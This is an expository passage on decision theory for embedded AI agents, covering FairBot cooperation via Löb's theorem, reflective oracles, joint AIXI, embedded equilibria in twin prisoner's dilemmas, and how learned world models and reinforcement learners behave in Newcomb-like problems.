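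Gelb describes the decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that an agent could run as code while learning from its environment. Functional decision theory gives the best advice in all of these examples, but somebody has to draw the arrows from the agent's computation to the rest of the world. An agent using the approximation can in principle learn such dependencies, because a hypothesis about a predictor is another set of distributions that its experience can support or refute. However, its initial hypotheses must include a suitable one, and no pseudocausal hypothesis is suitable for the full-box version without noise.

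Computation is a further obstacle. For models in which the agent observes the full state, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a finite number of steps and bounds on how much an agent loses while learning. In the Newcomb-like models, the agent can't observe the prediction, so these results don't directly apply. These models also store a complete predicted policy in every state. An agent that makes a yes-or-no choice after each of five yes-or-no observations can face 62 situations, so it has 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion, possible policies.

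## Agents whose models contain themselves and each other

In the Newcomb-like problems so far, one party predicts and the other chooses. Prediction is harder when each party has to predict the other. Suppose two programs, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's code. Each decides by running the other and copying what it does. A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither ever acts. A faster computer doesn't help, because a complete simulation of B has to contain a complete simulation of A. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent inside its environment must rely on models that fit there too, and two agents can't each hold a full working copy of the other.

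One could stop after a fixed number of levels by assuming that the innermost program does something simple. Some methods for training groups of AI agents do this implicitly. Each agent takes into account that the others are learning, but assumes that they don't take its own learning into account. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this assumption is inconsistent if every agent uses the same method.

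### Ways out of mutual simulation

A program can sometimes establish what another program does without running it. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is looking for a fact that depends on its own success. The argument uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and the system can prove that P is true if provable because each FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

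1. Suppose P is provable. Then there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the other one does.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof about its opponent and cooperates, so P is true.
3. These two steps use only the programs' code, so the proof system can carry them out. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

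By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. This looks suspicious, but the proof is short. Logicians know how to build a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, and the two together give a proof of P. Since we assume that P is true if it is provable, P is true if S is provable. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

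FairBot defects against a program that always defects, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. A real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, and Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that a version of the argument still works if that limit is large enough.

Caspar Oesterheld's proposal, also from 2019, keeps the simulation but makes sure it ends. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each new run has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The innermost program cooperates, and each program copies the one it simulated, so the real players cooperate too.

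An opponent can't profit by exploiting the program's unconditional cooperation if ε is small. In the version of the dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected payoff is then 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which rises with q whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

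A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about any program, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each query specifies a program and a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The only consistent oracle returns each answer half the time, which makes the probability exactly 1/2. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015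 that there is an oracle whose answers are consistent for every program at once.

There can be more than one consistent set of answers. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and each player's program queries whether the other's probability of heads is above 1/2. If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, both must play heads half the time. If both want to match, three outcomes are consistent: both play heads, both play tails, or both play heads half the time.

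| Method | How it ends the regress | Format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search | It proves a fact about both programs without running either | Constraint solving |
| Random stopping | One of the nested runs cooperates without looking further | Simulation |
| Reflective oracle | Its answers about all programs are consistent with one another | Constraint solving |

When two FairBots, A and B, play each other, A cooperates if and only if there is a proof that B does, and B cooperates if and only if there is a proof that A does. The equations for simple copying, a = b and b = a, had two solutions, but with provability in the equations, the only solution is that both cooperate. A reflective oracle is a much larger fixed point that covers every program. But once its answers exist, each program can run forward as usual and consult the oracle.

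No ordinary program can compute an exact reflective oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but it doesn't indicate when it has settled.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes prediction fails because no correct forecast exists. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box is deterministic and easy to build. An onlooker who sees the forecast go in can predict the flash, but whoever has to supply the forecast will always be wrong. The map from forecast to flash has no fixed point, as in the inverter loop, so a better computer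 or a constraint solver would not help the forecaster.

Allowing probabilistic forecasts helps only with some boxes. If the box receives a forecast probability p of green and flashes green with probability 1 − p, then p = 1/2 is correct. If it flashes red whenever p is at least 1/2 and green otherwise, every forecast is wrong. The reflective oracle avoids this problem because it never gives a program the exact probability. It only answers whether the probability is above a given threshold, and its answer may be random when the two are equal.

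Ismael argues that even in a deterministic world, a predictor inside that world can't know enough about the past to guarantee a correct forecast. In Newtonian physics, however many past events the predictor lists, another object could still arrive and interfere, unless the list also states that nothing else exists. In special relativity, influences can reach the box from places that were too far away to have affected the predictor when it made its forecast. Someone outside the world could know its total state and calculate everything, but couldn't give the box a forecast.

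In 1965, Michael Scriven considered a version of such a device in which the prediction is not announced. The device has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of what it predicts. The two opponents are then simulating each other, which raises the question of which computes faster. In Ismael's version, speed doesn't matter because the box acts only after receiving the forecast.

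A forecast can also make itself true. If a machine has to predict the word about to appear on its own screen, whatever word it displays is right. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. A person can settle what they will decide without any risk of being mistaken, and can then treat the decision as new information about what will happen. The physicist Seth Lloyd attributes the feeling of freedom to the lack of any shortcut for predicting one's own decision. Ismael answers that a shortcut wouldn't remove the freedom, because a person who learned its result could still do the opposite.

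An agent whose model assigns probabilities to what the agent will do must still be able to compare its options. Doing both is harder than planning from outside the world, as the theory of ideal learning agents shows.

### From AIXI to a joint model

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step it sends an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well and chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward.

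AIXI's actions enter each environment as outside inputs, so AIXI is in the same position as Alexei playing the video game. Its percepts change its beliefs, but its own actions don't count as evidence about anything. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI will do.

An obvious repair is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and have each hypothesis predict both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. After each action, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that action higher probability, then uses the new weights to predict the next percept. Its reasoning therefore follows action-evidential decision theory.

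Joint AIXI can fail to learn very simple environments. Suppose the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model's probability that the next reward will match does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the whole run of matching rewards shrinks to zero, while AIXI's probability for the same run stays above a fixed positive number.

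This depends on the joint model's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which happens because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales them to add up to 1, the model learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequence, which no program can generate.

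Joint AIXI averages all the hypotheses and then conditions the average on the act. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that instead conditions each hypothesis on the act separately and then averages the results. Within a hypothesis, the act can still be evidence about the next percept, but only percepts change the hypotheses' weights. This model assigns any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI assigns it, so it avoids the failure with the matching rewards.

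### An agent that has to trust itself

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) adds a reflective oracle to the joint model. Both the agent and its hypotheses can query the oracle, so the hypotheses can represent the agent's own behaviour. Standard results then guarantee that the agent's predictions become accurate for the acts it actually takes.

Wyeth's agent chooses only its next action. It predicts its later actions along with everything else, and picks the next action with the highest expected future reward, conditional on taking that action. Predicting its own actions is useful if something might interfere with its decisions. Wyeth's example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms with a plan to behave properly, because it plans its later actions instead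 of predicting them. An agent that predicts them can learn to stay out.

But such an agent may trust itself too little. Suppose it is on an island, where staying is worth 0.5, and reaching another island is worth 1. It can swim well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink, which is worth 0. If it thinks it has less than a 50% chance of choosing to swim, it stays where it is and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole route would jump in, but would lose the protection against interference. Wyeth presented a proof that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal in a deterministic environment, but has since found an error in it and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

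Another of Wyeth's results makes a joint model less important. A related agent, Self-AIXI, has separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment. With a reflective oracle, the separate and joint models give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so either can learn to make the predictions that the other makes from the start. Wyeth concludes that the two models differ only in their initial bias. However, the constant can be enormous, and an agent that meets its twin for a single round has no time to learn.

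### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory of such agents. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ gives a probability λ(a | h) to the agent's next action a and a probability λ(e | h, a) to the percept e that follows, where h is the record so far. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and averages them, using these weights, into a mixture ρ. When it acts, it updates the weights on its own act:

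w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

It uses these new weights to predict the percept, and updates again once the percept arrives. A decoupled agent, such as AIXI, updates only on percepts. To plan, an embedded agent compares policies by the percepts its mixture predicts given the acts each policy would take. Meulemans and colleagues call the best policy by this standard an embedded best response.

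Conditioning in this way follows evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it allows new ways to cooperate, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily work out the effects of interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, who already accepts that cooperating twins do better than defecting ones.

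The theory needs a measure of how far the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which may include other agents, carry information about each other. For a single universe, this is

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

and its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. Suppose there are two possible policies, always cooperate and always defect, and the agent considers them equally likely for itself. It thinks that its opponent is a copy with probability 1/2 and otherwise has a policy drawn independently.

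| Universe | Weight | Weight if the policies were independent | S, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always cooperate | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.585 |
| Both always defect | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.585 |
| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 1/8 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 1/8 | 1/4 | −1 |

The mutual information is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. If S were zero for every universe, the embedded agent would behave exactly like a decoupled one.

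S also affects how quickly the agent learns. The mixture's total expected prediction error in a universe λ, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w(λ). If both players always cooperate, this limit is 1.415 bits with linked beliefs and 2 bits with independent ones. If the players' actions differ, linking the beliefs raises the limit from 2 bits to 3. Averaged over the agent's prior, linked beliefs never predict worse than independent ones.

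A prior that favours short programs makes such links unavoidable. Describing a universe with two copies of an agent takes only one agent program and an instruction to use it twice, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes two programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always produces positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. They also say that it favours a high probability of meeting copies, but this is less clear because pairs of unrelated agents vastly outnumber pairs of copies. Each unrelated pair has a tiny weight, but together they can weigh as much as the copies.

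### The twin prisoner's dilemma, worked through

The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let α be the agent's probability that its opponent is an exact copy, and let c be the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior cooperates in this round. If the opponent isn't a copy, the agent treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from that prior.

| Agent's beliefs | Its act | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Expected payoff |
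| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | Cooperate | α + (1 − α)c | 2α + 2(1 − α)c |
| Joint | Defect | (1 − α)c | 1 + 2(1 − α)c |
| Decoupled | Cooperate | c | 2c |
| Decoupled | Defect | c | 1 + 2c |

For the decoupled agent, defecting is always better by 1. For the joint agent, cooperating is better by 2α − 1, so it cooperates if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. If it is certain that its opponent is a copy, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

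Meulemans and colleagues also let two such agents play many rounds. The agents are copies of each other but don't know it, and each cares only about the payoff in the current round. As an invented example, suppose α starts at 0.4 and a policy drawn from the prior has a 20 per cent chance of cooperating in each of the first three rounds if both players have defected until then.

| Round | Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
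| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.040 | 1.240 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 1.127 | 1.218 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 1.216 | 1.196 |

Both agents defect in the first two rounds. Each round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, since two independent policies would sometimes have acted differently. In the third round both cooperate. Independent policies would rarely have switched in the same round, so the probability that the agents are copies jumps to 0.84, and they cooperate from then on.

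In general, the agents cooperate after k rounds of mutual defection if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that a policy defects in all k rounds. If α is too low, they defect forever. For instance, this happens when α is 0.2 or less and the policies that never cooperate with a constant defector have a total prior probability of 1/4. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on the prior as well as on their being copies.

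### Where these agents end up

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, which the player treats as fixed when it considers changing its own. The only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which a player treats a change in its own act as evidence about the other players. All players know a probability distribution q over possible universes, and they use it when they consider an act that their actual policies never produce. If q assigns probability only to universes in which twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

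In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player uses its own beliefs instead of a shared q. Those beliefs must agree with what actually happens, and each player's policy must be a best response to its own beliefs. The main convergence theorem covers agents that observe every act and play embedded best responses in an infinitely repeated game. For any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play best responses to beliefs within ε of the truth about the rest of the game. If all the agents have the same mixture, their play also comes within ε of an embedded equilibrium.

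The theorem requires each agent's prior to give every finite record a positive probability, so that the agent can condition on any act. The prior must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agents in it.

The grain-of-truth condition leads to the same regress as mutual simulation. Suppose each agent has a list of policies that the other might follow. The condition requires these lists to contain the best policies of agents who reason with the same lists. If agent 2's best policy is missing from agent 1's list, adding it changes agent 1's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from agent 2's list, and so on.

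A reflective oracle again supplies the fixed point, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. Its oracle answers questions about the mixture itself, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p, and the mixture averages over programs that can consult the same oracle. An ordinary reflective oracle must assign outputs, possibly arbitrary ones, to programs that run forever, while the inductor's oracle excludes those programs. However, the inductor requires all the agents to share a prior and limits the number of queries each can make per act, so no agent can plan infinitely far ahead.

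### A correlation in forward order

All these universes run forward in time. In a repeated game, the players in each universe act independently in every round, given the record so far, and neither player's act affects the other's in the same round. The correlation between their acts comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Its own cooperation is evidence that it is in a universe where agents like it cooperate, and so that its twin cooperates too. The unknown universe plays the same role as the hidden bit d in the predictor example.

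The argument against simulators assumed that the choice enters from outside, which is false of these models. Constraint solving is still necessary, but its purpose here is to make the agents' beliefs about one another consistent. It doesn't change the order of events in any universe.

An agent that takes its choice as an outside input can even learn to cooperate with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues give a decoupled agent a hypothesis in which the environment copies the agent's action and returns the copy as the opponent's move. If this hypothesis has prior probability α, the agent cooperates under almost the same condition as before. It does so because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's.

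Meulemans and colleagues think a high α is harder to justify here, because the copying environment is ad hoc, whereas identical agents make a universe simpler. But "return the agent's act" is a very short program, so a prior that favours short programs gives it considerable weight too. The better objection is that the copying hypothesis, like the looped equations for the twins, fails if someone forces the agent to take a particular action.

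### Acts that the agent never takes

When the twins have settled into cooperation, their models give defection a probability that approaches zero. In the limit, the conditional probability of the twin's act given defection is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it as the limit of its values in models that give defection a small probability ε, as ε goes to zero. The result depends on which models they use.

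| Probabilities in the approximating models | Twin's act if the agent defects | Value of defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate: 1 − ε; both defect: ε | Defects | 1 |
| Both cooperate: 1 − ε; only the agent defects: ε | Cooperates | 3 |

In both rows, the probability that the players cooperate approaches 1. Cooperating is worth 2, so only the first row supports cooperation. Nothing that happens in actual play can show which row is right. In an embedded equilibrium, the distribution q determines which row is right, but q has to come from somewhere else, such as the knowledge that the designers trained both agents from one program. Functional decision theory similarly needs outside information to determine its arrows.

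The measure S doesn't fix this either. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that it counts any correlation between policy and environment, whether or not the correlation comes from agents being alike. A prior that linked petting kittens with a parasite would therefore recreate the toxoplasmosis problem.

False beliefs about untried acts can also last forever. Outside simple repeated games, an agent may have to learn its rewards as well as the other players' behaviour. If it wrongly believes that any departure from its routine leads to disaster, it may never depart from it and so never discover the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, and that the same holds for decoupled agents and the corresponding subjective Nash equilibrium. Convergence to such an equilibrium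 guarantees accurate predictions about what the agents do, but not about what would happen if they did something else.

Agents that plan only a few steps ahead have a related problem. They rely on the model's forecast of their own later acts, as Wyeth's agent does on its island. One proof that such agents end up planning optimally assumes that trying an unusual act doesn't make the agent's forecast of its later behaviour much worse. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for priors that favour short programs, but that it isn't needed if the agents look further ahead as time goes on.

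More exploration would help agents correct mistaken beliefs about acts they never take. One exploration method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt such methods to agents that treat their own acts as evidence.

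## Learned world models that predict one step at a time

The agents in the last section need more computing power than any real machine has. Engineers also build agents that learn a world model from recorded experience, usually a step-by-step simulator that takes actions as input. According to the argument that simulators leave something out, such a model can't represent a correlation between the agent's act and an earlier prediction. An agent that plans with this model can still learn to take one box, because the model gets its probabilities from records in which acts and predictions were correlated.

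### From camera frames to imagined futures

A camera frame contains far more detail than an agent needs, so these models first compress it into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A second network then predicts the next embedding. In the small robot-control model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeWorldModel*, the two parts are

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the current frame, zₜ its embedding, aₜ the action and ẑₜ₊₁ the predicted next embedding. The encoder doesn't receive the action. The action enters only in the predictor, where it rescales the network's internal signals at every layer. The predictor can also use several earlier frames, but a mask prevents it from using later ones, so nothing the model computes for time t can depend on the action taken at t.

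Maes and colleagues train both parts on recorded frames and actions, without rewards. The training reduces the squared distance between ẑₜ₊₁ and the embedding of the actual next frame. If this were the only objective, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, which would make the next one trivial to predict. A second term in the training objective prevents this by pushing the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

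To plan, the agent encodes the current frame and an image of the goal. It draws random action sequences, applies the predictor repeatedly to each one, and measures how far the last predicted embedding is from the goal's. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones and repeats the process. Because errors build up over a long rollout, the agent carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence before planning again from a new frame. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) calls this combination of an encoder and an action-conditioned predictor a common pattern. In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), Chu, Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "simulator" for models that can chain one-step predictions into useful rollouts like these.

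The other main use of a learned model is to train a policy inside it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the Dreamer family of systems, the model also predicts rewards. The policy picks an action, the model returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward r̂ₜ, and so on for a number of imagined steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value that the policy learns to increase as

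Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁].

Here γ discounts later rewards, and v is another network's estimate of the reward still to come. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on further imagined steps instead of that estimate. Recent variants such as the one in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) change how the model learns its hidden states but keep this procedure. Once training ends, the policy can act without the model.

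In both uses, the planner or the policy supplies the action from outside. But the model's answers come from records of what followed each action in the past. Zhu writes out what such a model approximates. In simplified form, with s for everything hidden from the agent and h for the record so far, it is

P(o′ | h, a) = Σₛ P(o′ | s, a) P(s | h, a).

The last factor contains the act a, so the act counts as evidence about the hidden state. This is the formula for conditioning; intervening would use P(s | h) as the last factor instead. The model therefore takes an action as input like a simulator, but its predictions come from conditioning on the act.

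### Newcomb's problem, round after round

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times with a closed box and learns what it has won only after choosing. The predictor foresees each act with 99 per cent accuracy, including acts the agent picks at random to explore. The agent therefore wins the million dollars about 99 per cent of the time when it takes one box and 1 per cent of the time when it takes both. Its model learns this correlation as if it were an effect of the act. When the planner supplies each act to the model, it gets expected winnings of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same values as by conditioning on the act, so it takes one box.

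The agent could not discover the mistake from experience, because its records would be the same if a machine filled the box after the choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a simple experiment in which unmodified learning agents faced Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma. In each, they learned the act with the highest expected utility given the payoffs they received.

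If the agent sees the contents before it chooses, the model can't store the correlation in this way. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both pays $1,000 more. The model learns this correctly, so the agent takes both boxes every time and averages $11,000, while an agent that always took one box would average $990,000. The model predicts the contents before the planner supplies the act, so it has nowhere to record that they go together. (A predictor that merely extrapolates from earlier rounds is different. Today's act then really does affect tomorrow's box, and a model with enough memory can learn this as an ordinary effect.)

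Kosoy remarked that almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to take one box in the repeated Newcomb's problem with a closed box, but fails at repeated counterfactual mugging and repeated XOR blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 arrives after tails, in rounds where the agent does nothing, so it never counts towards the value of paying $100 after heads. The agent learns to refuse and gets nothing, although always paying would earn $4,950 a round on average.

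In XOR blackmail, by contrast, the agent learns to pay, because in its recorded rounds with a letter, the house was sound whenever it paid and had termites whenever it refused. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, paying costs the agent an extra $990 a round on average, for no benefit.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an even purer example of dependence on hypothetical behaviour. The environment runs a copy of the agent to find out what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its actual act is the same, and −1 otherwise. Its ordinary record of acts and observations doesn't include the hypothetical act on which the reward depends.

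### A predictor that reads the policy

So far the predictor has foreseen each act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out that this makes the closed-box problem an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the act. They think it is more realistic for AI to assume that the predictor knows only the probability of each act, because a program can choose at random, and someone who knows its source code may know the probabilities but not how each draw will turn out. In their Newcomb-like decision processes, the next state and the reward depend on the policy as well as the state and the act.

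Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. This experiment may well favour careful driving. But once everybody knows that these cars are always careful, people start to cut them off, and careful driving works less well than it did in the experiment.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds 10 if the predictor fills it and nothing if it doesn't, and the second box always holds 5. If the agent's policy takes only the first box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p, independently of the action the agent then samples. Taking only the first box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5.

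| Policy's chance of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for both | Average for the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, but policies that take one box more often yield more overall. The best policy is to take one box every time.

What an agent learns here depends on how it uses its records. Suppose an agent tracks the average payoff of each act, chooses the act with the higher average in 99 per cent of rounds, and explores the other in 1 per cent. If it starts by mostly taking both boxes, it sees averages of 5.1 for taking both and 0.1 for taking one, and never changes its policy. If it starts by mostly taking one box, its average for that act is about 9.9. The first time it explores taking both, it will almost certainly get 15,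 so it switches to that policy. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty. Two payoffs of 5 lower the average for taking both to 8.3, and the agent switches back. In the long run, roughly one payoff of 5 cancels each exploratory 15. An agent that starts with one box therefore takes one box in about 98 per cent of rounds, even though its policy never settles.

Maes and colleagues' system is trained on stored records from several policies. Suppose a world model is trained this way on 1,000 rounds from the policy in the first row and 1,000 from the policy in the last row.

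| Act | Rounds from the first policy | Rounds from the second policy | Combined average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 990, averaging 9.9 | 10, averaging 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Both boxes | 10, averaging 14.9 | 990, averaging 5.1 | 5.2 |

A model that sees only the act will predict 9.8 for one box and 5.2 for both, although taking both was better by 5 under each policy. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because the act is evidence about which policy was running, and the predictor responded to the policy. If the model also sees recent rounds, it can work out the policy from them. The act then provides almost no further evidence, and the model predicts that taking both is better. Knowledge of one's own urges has the same effect in the tickle defence. So two accurate models trained on the same data can recommend opposite acts, depending on whether they have a memory.

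Changing the predictor also reverses the result in XOR blackmail. Once the policy is fixed, the chance of termites given a letter is the same whether the agent pays or refuses on this occasion. Refusing saves $1,000, so the agent learns to refuse.

### Where learning can settle

Bell and colleagues study agents that store a value for each act in each state and have no world model. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent has that policy. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided that the agent ends up choosing the acts it values most and that its values become accurate for the final policy. If some other act were better under that policy, the agent would come to value it more and switch to it.

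In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so such an agent can't converge to the best policy. The agent in the example avoids this result only because it never converges. If its exploration faded slowly towards zero without ever stopping, its share of one-box rounds would approach 100 per cent, which is consistent with the conditions they prove for long-run frequencies. An agent that stops exploring early can also keep taking one box, because it never learns that taking both would pay more.

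Ratifiable policies can also be the best ones. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller's policy does. The traveller does best by choosing evenly between the cities, and this is the only ratifiable policy. But an agent that nearly always takes its favourite act never chooses evenly, so it can't converge. Agents whose probability of choosing an act rises gradually with its learned value can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated such agents on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad. As long as the randomness in their choices faded slowly, the agents reliably learned to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. This policy is both ratifiable and optimal.

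Learning can fail to converge even when the agent chooses smoothly. If the environment responds continuously to the policy, at least one ratifiable policy always exists, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which learning pushes the agent away from it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with losses ten times as large as wins. The agents kept cycling, and the cycles grew longer and longer for those that nearly always took their favourite act. Bell and colleagues suspect that no such agent converges in this game but haven't proved it.

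Later work on performative reinforcement learning studies almost the same situation. A policy for recommending videos changes what people want to watch, and a policy for routing traffic changes where the congestion is. The standard goal is a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is again to take both boxes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that earlier methods all aim for stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and looks for a method that finds the best policy.

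Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent draw a policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The agent can then get as close as it likes to local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. Local stability weights a possible improvement by how often the agent's current policies visit the states where it would help, while global stability weights it by how often the improved policy would visit them, which is what matters when deciding whether to switch. Mandal gives an example in which perfect local stability is possible but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. Random choice therefore removes some of the failures that Bell and colleagues found, but others return when acts have long-term consequences.

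Bell and colleagues didn't analyse agents that plan with a learned model, but such agents have a similar problem if the model has no input for the policy. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the usual formula for evaluating a policy with a model, which averages the rewards over imagined rollouts. The policy supplies the acts in those rollouts but isn't an input to the rule for the next state, so evaluating "always take one box" can't show that the predictor would respond to that policy. Bell and colleagues mention learning the expected reward as a function of the whole policy as one remedy. They note that earlier agents of this kind usually converge to the policy that EDT would rank highest among those the agents consider. It is unclear how practical this is when there are very many policies.

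Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that evaluates policies by comparing a list of candidate values for p, the probability of taking one box. In their version the boxes hold 10 and 1, and the predictor reads the policy with accuracy α, where 0.5 is chance. The average reward is 10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p. This rises with p when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means α above 0.55. In simulations the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that comparing policies gives the right answer once the dependence is in the model, but not that an agent can discover the dependence.

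### Environment, agent and joint models

The combined records in the example came from the predictor and two policies, so a model trained on them describes all three. Baltieri and colleagues give a general account of this ambiguity. An environment model predicts observations given any actions, an agent model predicts actions given any observations, and a joint model predicts both with neither supplied. Each model treats two records of the past as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. Since the three models predict different things, they divide the past into states differently, and in general one can't get the joint model's states by simply combining the states of the other two.

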